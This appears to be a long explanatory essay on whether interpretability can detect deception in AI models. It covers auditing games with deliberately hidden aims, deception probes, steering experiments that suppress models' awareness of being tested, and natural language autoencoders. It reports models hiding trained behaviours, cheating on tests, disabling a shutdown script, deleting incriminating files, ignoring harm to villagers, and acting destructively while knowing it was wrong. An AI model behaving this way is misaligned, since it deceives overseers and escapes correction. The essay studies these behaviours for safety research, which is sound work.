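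By May 2025 Nanda had also changed his mind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he says he once believed interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now thinks people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Its tools make errors, researchers have no list of a model's true thoughts to check the results against, and proving that a model contains no deception is very hard. He doesn't expect any current method to be reliable enough for an AI far more intelligent than people, though he admits he can't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

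One reader suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out any deception in the rest. Another reader replied that existing explanations cover only small parts of a model and account for at most 20 to 50% of those parts.

Nanda also listed behavioural tests that a deceptive model would find harder to pass than a conversation. Researchers can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or edit its written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded that nobody is testing it. A model that lies carefully enough could still pass them all, and Amodei raised the same objection to relying on conversation.

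Potts says he would be convinced that interpretability's partnership with AI safety was going to work if interpretability had played a meaningful part in finding or fixing ChatGPT's flattery, but he has no success story to point to. He advises the field to diversify away from safety, deepen its theory, and produce more concrete improvements to models. Users can see flattery, though, so the ChatGPT case doesn't test whether internal methods can find what a model hides. Researchers have tested that mainly by deliberately hiding things in models.

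### Hidden aims that researchers planted

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and others reported the game that Amodei cited. They gave a model a tendency to exploit a loophole, trained it to conceal this aim, and had four teams search for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

Four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed. But a reader of Nanda's post thought prefilling, which requires no access to activations, had looked very powerful. Another game, by Jordan Taylor and others, used models that deliberately underperform on tests. Access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify these models, but this doesn't show that access to activations would have been enough.

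People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first round, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess, some with a milder method and others with a stricter one that also penalised confessions.

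The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It tried each tool 16 times on each model.

The three most successful tools were black-box. One gives the model raw text to continue outside the chat format, another makes it write the user's next message instead of its own, and the third, prefilling, supplies the start of its reply. None of them helped until a second model generated varied prompts for them.

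| What the investigator had | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and any one of the three black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and writing the user's message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools included a sparse autoencoder, two kinds of steering, and an "activation oracle", a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training. Steering towards honesty lowered this average because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The other four tools averaged about 51%. However, the raw-text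 tool with generated prompts reached 86.6% on the same models. After the stricter training, the internal tools did between 3 and 4 percentage points worse than chat alone.

Internal tools did help with particular behaviours. One document-trained model was biased against AI regulation. The investigator discovered this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with the activation oracle, but prefilling with generated prompts succeeded in 15 of 16. No internal tool exposed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

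This is a rare direct comparison, and the black-box methods did better. But the result depends on the investigator as well as the tools. For one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator had this clue but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed it up. On models that learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, so the black-box methods' better results don't make them dependable.

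### What a probe's accuracy leaves out

Probes need fewer resources than most of these tools. Nanda said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert" to them because they are simple and boring, and they work. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used linear probes to detect strategic deception. A reader of Nanda's post described these probes as 95 to 99% accurate and asked whether they could reach high reliability. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. He thought that level of confidence might be possible on a well-studied model in a field where researchers know the right answers.

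Even a very accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 97% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 10 answers in 10,000 are deceptive, it will catch nearly all of them and also flag about 100 honest answers, so only about one alarm in eleven will be real. That may be acceptable if a person or another model can check each alarm. The probe is much less useful to someone who has to prove that an alarm is correct, because the activations may be the only evidence.

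Another reader thought that, to decide whether to trust AI systems to help build their successors, developers might only need to know whether deception was rising or falling from one generation to the next. A probe could show this trend if its error rate stayed the same as the models changed, but Nanda doubts that it would.

### Suppressing awareness of a test

Less than two months after Potts said he had no success story, Anthropic published the experiment that the DeepMind team later used as its main example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had increasingly begun to remark during tests that it was being tested. Models that do this rarely do anything harmful afterwards. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which had tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception. Testers could therefore suspect the effect from behaviour alone. To measure it,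 they could have discarded every run in which the model mentioned a test, but this would work only if the model always mentioned a test whenever it recognised one.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports a search for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the finished model with a copy from earlier in its training. In tests of misconduct, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated text were among the ten whose activity had grown most. On one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so its own remarks couldn't have caused the increase. Ordinary documents produced little change.

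They then chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features from the autoencoder, such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time and measured how often it misbehaved.

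| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, every direction made the model mention testing less, but many caused little or no misbehaviour. Steering with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones reduced these mentions by less and caused no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't simply a result of disturbing the model. This control is weaker for the vectors from contrasting prompts, because they varied in size.

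In one scenario, the model played an assistant that had shared a company's secrets and then learned that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused to delete the evidence and didn't mention a test. When the researchers steered it towards believing that it was just having a conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. In a longer scenario, the model normally recognised that it was being tested and declined to run a mine. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it kept the mine running after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

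The steered model still misbehaved no more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4. On the first test this is only mildly reassuring, because Sonnet 4's rate was about 11% and 100 prompts are too few to distinguish 9% from 11%. On the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, so it is much more likely that the steered model is really better.

### Why the steering result is not an explanation

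The experiment shows that some tests probably made the model look better than it was. Anthropic guesses that a model behaves better when it recognises a test because it becomes more mindful of its ethical principles, but the steering didn't trace those steps. Some directions affected only what the model said about tests, while others also affected what it did. The researchers suggest that recognising a test and talking about it may depend on different representations, and that saying "this is a test" might itself make the model behave better.

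They also couldn't rule out the DeepMind team's concern that a direction might combine awareness with ethics, though they think this is less likely because the contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad conduct. The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In the run where the model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the deletion, which unsteered models usually do even when they misbehave. The researchers had adjusted the steering strength by hand to get the largest effect without obvious damage.

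A causal explanation would identify the steps that lead the model from recognising a test to refusing, and predict in which scenarios steering will change its behaviour. A developer deciding how far to trust a test may not need that much, but shouldn't take the 8 or 9% as how often the model would misbehave in real use, where nobody will be steering it.

The experiment also didn't show a model scheming. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, though it says the search was far from conclusive. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading situations, and didn't pursue aims of its own.

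### Internal evidence in later system cards

When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also kept noticing tests, Anthropic withheld the full results of three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The blogger Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it doesn't trust those results to represent real situations. Withholding them was honest, but it left readers without a measurement of how the model behaved in those scenarios.

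By 2026, Anthropic's system cards regularly included experiments on internal awareness. A blog post, *What is this*, describes one in which suppressing the representation of being in a test made Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, behave more deceptively. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

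The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 goes beyond awareness of tests. It reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it knows at the time that they are transgressive. Anthropic could see the actions without interpretability, but it needed some evidence of what the model knew. Giving the model better information might fix an honest mistake, but it wouldn't help if the model already knew the action was wrong.

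Such readings depend on what the features mean. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of Anthropic's methods for studying Claude Mythos Preview, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Segerie's objection about guns applies here, because a feature for manipulation might be active when a model plans to manipulate someone or when it notices that someone else is doing so. The researchers used gradients to select features that affected the output, but this does not show whether a feature represents the model's own plan or someone else's manipulation.

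Behavioural methods have also improved. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes how Anthropic dealt with a model that mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors. Anthropic tried the model out within the company and tested it in isolated environments that the company believed the model couldn't tell from real use, with good results. But two behavioural measures of the model's awareness gave opposite results, and Anthropic concluded that one of them was wrong. It would be useful to know whether measures of the model's internals agreed with the one Anthropic kept.

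These findings provide evidence about how far to trust behavioural tests and, in the case of Mythos 5, about what the model knew when it did something visibly wrong. In none of them did interpretability expose a hidden aim that behavioural tests had missed.

### Reading what the model writes

The main alternative to internal methods is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Another language model can do this and flag anything suspicious, and the DeepMind team used written reasoning to find out why Gemini disabled its shutdown script. For dangerous systems short of superintelligence, Nanda would probably try this before interpretability. He accepts that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but he thinks a model working at the limit of its abilities probably has to write down intermediate steps because it can't do all the work internally.

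A short plan to mislead someone may be simple enough that a model doesn't need to write it down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly criticises Anthropic's methods because monitoring misses any reasoning that never appears in the text. It adds that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. A model can also have evidence that its reasoning is being monitored, as in an example Nanda gave in his interview.

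One reader of Nanda's post expected future systems to reason in a form people can't read, and so preferred safeguards that don't rely on written reasoning. Another thought that training against written reasoning could do more damage than a switch to an unreadable form. Amodei similarly feared that training on a scan would make the scan less reliable.

Internal methods have an advantage in such cases. When Sonnet 4.5 declined to delete the incriminating files, it wrote nothing about a test, so a monitor looking for signs that it suspected one would have found none. Steering still changed what it did. A single scenario can't show how often this happens, and the steering may have impaired the model, but this result is the kind of evidence needed to support Amodei's claim. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't include a monitor of written reasoning in their tools, so their benchmark can't show which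 method finds more.

Researchers could also compare a model's written reasoning with its internals. If the two conflict, as they did when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it adds, developers have a reason to trust the text less. If they agree on many hard tasks, reading the text alone may be enough for most purposes.

### Planted deception and the natural kind

Researchers mostly test detectors on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given faults, because they then know what the detectors should find. For example, *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently under evaluation, which gives steering a known target. Deception that nobody trained into a model, if it occurs, may look quite different internally.

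Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others showing that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. Artificial training also helps black-box tools. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault is likely to produce something similar when it continues raw text, which probably helps explain the 86.6%.

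The artificial cases could also make internal methods look worse than they are. One of Nanda's readers pointed out that companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a test model. A commercial model's words may be much less informative than a test model's, while the activations of both might be about equally informative. If so, black-box tools would lose more accuracy than internal tools when researchers moved from test models to commercial ones, but nobody has measured whether they do.

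Sheshadri and colleagues found that success depended heavily on how they had trained the models. Average success across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, although the 14 behaviours were the same. They don't know which group most resembles a future commercial model, so they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model. They also left the original model's own quirks in place but scored only the planted behaviour, so an investigator could find a real fault and still fail.

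Hubinger's robot is harder to recreate as a test case. Researchers usually train a test model to practise its deception, which gives a detector something to find. A model that would deceive people only in a situation it has never encountered may have nothing in its activations to detect until that situation arises.

### A test on deception that nobody planted

A decisive test would need deception that arose without anyone intending it, and a way to confirm it that relied on neither internal methods nor behavioural testing. Developers could collect predictions from two teams before each release. One team would examine the model's internals, and the other would use prompts, realistic trials and the model's written reasoning. With equal time and computing power, each would record what harmful behaviour it expected the model to hide during testing and show later. After months of use, developers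 would check the predictions against incident reports and logs. Both teams would need to have the same false-alarm rate, because a team could catch every deceptive model simply by flagging all models.

The models that only one team caught would matter more than which team caught more overall. Suppose 40 models had hidden something serious, and the black-box team flagged 24 of them and the internal team 20. If the black-box team had missed 8 of those 20, the internal team would have flagged fewer models but raised the total from 24 to 32. A second black-box team might have found the same 8, so the researchers would need to run one for comparison.

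Collecting 40 such cases could take years, and researchers could never use the logs to identify a model that kept deceiving people successfully. The test could still show whether internal methods find real deception that behavioural methods miss. If the internal team repeatedly found nothing new, supporters of internal methods would have to argue that these methods would catch better deceivers after failing to catch weaker ones.

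## Can an explanation be both faithful and easy for people to use?

Researchers who find a warning sign in a model's activations often have to explain it to someone who can't read activations, such as the executive who decides whether to release the model. People who want causal accuracy or safety will judge the explanation by how well it matches the model's computation, while those who care most about human understanding will judge it by what the executive learns. Kim and colleagues, who take the second view, compare a self-explaining model to a teacher, whose success depends on how much the student understands. They accept that explanations may be less complete as a result.

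### A mistake about random numbers

A mistake by Gemma-3-27B, one of Google's open models, shows how faithfulness and ease of use can conflict. A user's script had a function that took two inputs, "max" and "min", picked a random whole number from 0 to one less than max, and added min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returned numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 sampled answers, but in only 1 when they renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

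Suppose someone explains the mistake by saying that Gemma is careless with arithmetic. This explanation is easy to remember, and it correctly predicts that Gemma will get the original script wrong. But it also predicts that Gemma will get the renamed script wrong, which almost never happens. A printout of every activation matches the computation exactly, but readers learn nothing from it.

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that Gemma relied on the names, which suggest a range, and didn't trace the arithmetic. Their explanation is about as short as the first one and correctly predicts what renaming will do. A short explanation can be accurate, at least about which words in the prompt mattered. This one doesn't cover what the network did with those words, and a safety researcher might want to know whether Gemma also computed the right range but didn't use it.

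### From an activation to a paragraph

The conflict is sharpest when a model's internals are explained in ordinary language, because a fluent paragraph is easy to read whether or not it is true. An activation verbaliser is a language model that takes another model's activation as input and describes it in words. Some verbalisers, such as the activation oracle that Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator, answer questions. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a specific question. The main source on NLAs is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

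An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers put the activation where that token's own vector would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The second part, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to produce the original activation from it. The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

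FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h is the activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Suppose that guessing the average every time gives a mean squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructor's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Both parts train at the same time. The reconstructor learns to produce vectors closer to the activation, while the verbaliser gets a higher reward for text that leads to a closer vector. Nobody marks the descriptions right or wrong during this process. If "Korean court history" leads to a closer vector than "a bread recipe" does, the verbaliser becomes more likely to write about Korean history.

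Text can score well without being readable, and in some early runs it became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore first train both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote after reading a passage and imagining what a language model would be thinking at the end of it. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser's writing close to that initial style.

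### What NLAs have found

While testing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's text mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. This is a good result because these examples confirmed the hypothesis independently of the NLA.

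They also used the NLA to look for unstated evaluation awareness in the model. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the NLA's text for any of those tokens referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, none of the model's own outputs mentioned a test. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the flagging rate, and steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised it.

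In another test, an AI agent investigated a version of the model from Marks's auditing game. The model exploited known biases in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, while agents with a sparse autoencoder could not do so reliably. The NLA helped at only one of the two layers tested. At the later layer, its text mentioned individual biases but not the scoring system behind them.

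*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some evidence that NLAs can draw out information a model doesn't readily report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text.

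One objection is that a verbaliser might just guess at the surrounding text and rewrite it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of this. Researchers had fine-tuned copies of the same model to conceal different words ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). Given identical text, the verbaliser named the right word for each copy at between 14% and 27% of positions, which it couldn't have done from the text alone.

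### Identifying a state without describing it

A description can contain real information about an activation and still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe a hypothetical NLA whose text first links a state to apologetic words, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is trying to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor. If someone replaced the second part with the claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector. An intervention could distinguish the claim about bad news from the one about social class, because they predict different effects on what the model writes.

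Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), he took this mostly as a sign that the reconstruction was working, not that the descriptions were good.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post on a 2026 research project, tests how false the text can become. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way on Qwen2.5-7B, and another that started from summaries Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The first reached an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68. Claude then checked their claims against the original passages and rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as true, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The first NLA's share had fallen from 21% during reconstruction training.

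That training did remove useless text. When the researchers added "Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds. Unlike a sentence that never changes, a false claim that varies with the passage can help to identify an activation. Most of the useful information may also be in a small part of the text. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else, and an NLA that began with only the final paragraph of each summary still reached 0.67.

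These were small NLAs with little training data, and Anthropic's are much more accurate. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. But its FVE was only 0.61, so a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truer description.

All these figures concern claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. People build NLAs to learn about the model's thoughts, but claims about those are harder to check. Because the verbaliser may describe thoughts the model never had, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes, trusting claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best when there is other evidence to check against, which is when people need it least. Researchers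 can check why a model switched to Russian, but a commercial model with a hidden aim comes with no record of that aim. The tests of evaluation awareness have the same weakness. They show that something in the model varies with how artificial a prompt is, but that something could be a belief about being tested or just a response to the format.

### The price of readable text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how editing the text affects the reconstruction. Translating the text into French, paraphrasing it or shuffling its points made little difference. Removing its contradictions, or cutting it to two or three sentences, lowered the FVE substantially, so the loss came from leaving things out. A busy reader would probably want both of those changes. The writing also got steadily worse as training improved the reconstruction.

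Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. Doing this throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Doing it for only the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate, and their other measures held up except that the NLA became worse at reporting concepts they had injected into the model. This suggests that careful training can reduce the conflict.

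They also found that the training target causes some of the trouble. After the first 100 rounds, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though the reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because the information an investigator wants does little to help reconstruct the vector.

Karvonen and colleagues tested usefulness more directly. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, such as renaming "max" and "min", and asked for the probability that the change would alter the model's behaviour. They had already measured each change's effect by making it and resampling the answers. They counted a change as effective if it shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the shift was 15 points or less. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an activation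 oracle or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools made the predictions more accurate than those based on the transcript alone, and this held for predictors from three companies.

The NLA's text almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But it explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the effective changes, so the agent had to guess at the connection. This is a serious weakness in an explanation, although the study may understate what NLAs can do. Its agents couldn't intervene, and it tested predictions about prompts, while the auditing game tested whether an agent could find a hidden aim.

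### Asking the model itself

A model could also explain its own behaviour. The privileged access hypothesis holds that a model may have information about its internal states that outsiders would struggle to recover. If so, a follow-up question in an ordinary chat might reveal something a probe had missed.

In the second part of their study, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own behavior. They showed a model its own transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter what it had done. They then scored its answer against the measured result. Earlier studies had mostly planted a hint in a question and asked whether the model would have answered differently without it. That test can be misleadingly easy. One earlier method gained 35 points on it but only 2 points on more general questions. Karvonen's models improved substantially on new cases, on prompts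 from another source and on planted hints, which had not appeared in their training. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results.

The improvement doesn't show that the model has privileged access to its own workings, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. A model could learn which kinds of change usually matter without introspecting. To test for privileged access, researchers could train a second, equally capable model on the same examples and see whether the first model still predicts its own behavior better than the second does.

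Barez and colleagues list four ways a model's self-explanations fail. The model may invent a plausible account, such as a derivation for an answer it had memorised. It may be poorly calibrated, so that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Its account may change when someone rephrases the question. And it may misreport strategically, to please the user or to hide an aim. Training has reduced some of these failures, and models in several studies learned to disclose hidden objectives with high accuracy. But Barez and colleagues don't think a model's own report can ever establish that it has no hidden aim.

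People have similar trouble. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Johansson and others (2005) asked participants which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked for reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences between the language of these explanations and that of explanations for real choices. Another study found that people could be highly confident in such mistaken reports. A listener judging the explanations by how convincing they sounded would have had little chance of spotting the false ones. The researchers could identify them only because they had recorded the original choices.

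An NLA's text or a model's account of itself may make readers more confident in a decision without making the decision better. Karvonen's experiment separates useful information from fluent text, but its readers were AI agents, so it can't show how much an explanation would help a person or raise their confidence.

### Test the explanation or teach the reader

Barez and colleagues recommend checking every self-explanation by intervention, for example by patching whichever fact the model says determined its answer. They also recommend rephrasing the question and comparing the explanation with the results of other methods.

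NLAs make some of these checks easy to set up, because researchers can edit the text. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's text suggested that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model with the difference between them. When they steered strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", but it followed the new plan only about half the time and some of its lines were odd.

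A second experiment is more persuasive. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit hadn't simply inserted the word "odd". Šekrst and Geld accept that the model's internal state affected its choice, but point out that this state could be a record of the instructions rather than a belief about them. The experiment was also fragile, and apparently doesn't work on the public version of the model.

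Testing every claim this way would take a lot of work. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and running one on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, even before anyone tests a claim. Researchers will have to limit testing to the claims that a decision depends on.

Kola Ayonrinde (2025) suggests teaching people new concepts instead of changing the explanation. In *Position: Interpretability is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, an ICLR workshop paper, he argues that a good explanation must be faithful, understandable to its particular reader and well communicated, and that current methods concentrate on faithfulness. He proposes "concept enrichment", which uses the model's own representations to teach the new concepts. It has two forms, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. As the names suggest, the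 first teaches the concepts beforehand and the second teaches them through questions and answers.

The network that adds by turning a circle shows why this could work. Someone who knows no trigonometry can learn that the network "adds angles", but that description is too vague to distinguish the clock method from the pizza method. After a few lessons on sines and cosines, the same person could follow the exact formulas without anyone simplifying them. The lessons with the grandmasters and the new words for machine concepts are based on a similar hope.

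However, teaching takes time, which an executive with a release decision due tomorrow may not have. Teaching also can't correct a false explanation. If an NLA describes a motive the model doesn't have, a reader who has studied the relevant concepts will still misunderstand the model. A difficult case will probably need both interventions, which can make an explanation more trustworthy, and teaching, which can make it more usable.

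### An experiment with readers

Researchers could test how much faithfulness conflicts with ease of use by writing several explanations of the same behaviour, from one sentence to a full account of the mechanism. They would first use interventions to score how faithful each explanation is. Then they would give each one to a different group of people, who would predict what the model would do after changes they hadn't seen and say how sure they were. Another group would see only the transcript. Half of each group would first learn the concepts in the full account.

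If the most faithful explanations still led to the worst predictions after the lessons, faithfulness and ease of use would really conflict, at least for that behaviour and that amount of teaching. If the lessons let people predict at least as well from the full account as from the best short one, anyone with time to learn could avoid the conflict. The confidence ratings would matter most for the short explanations. Suppose people with only the transcript got 60% of their predictions right and were 60% sure on average, while readers of a one-sentence explanation also got 60% right but were 85% sure. The explanation would have seemed good to almost everyone who read it, but it would have made them worse at judging when to trust the model.
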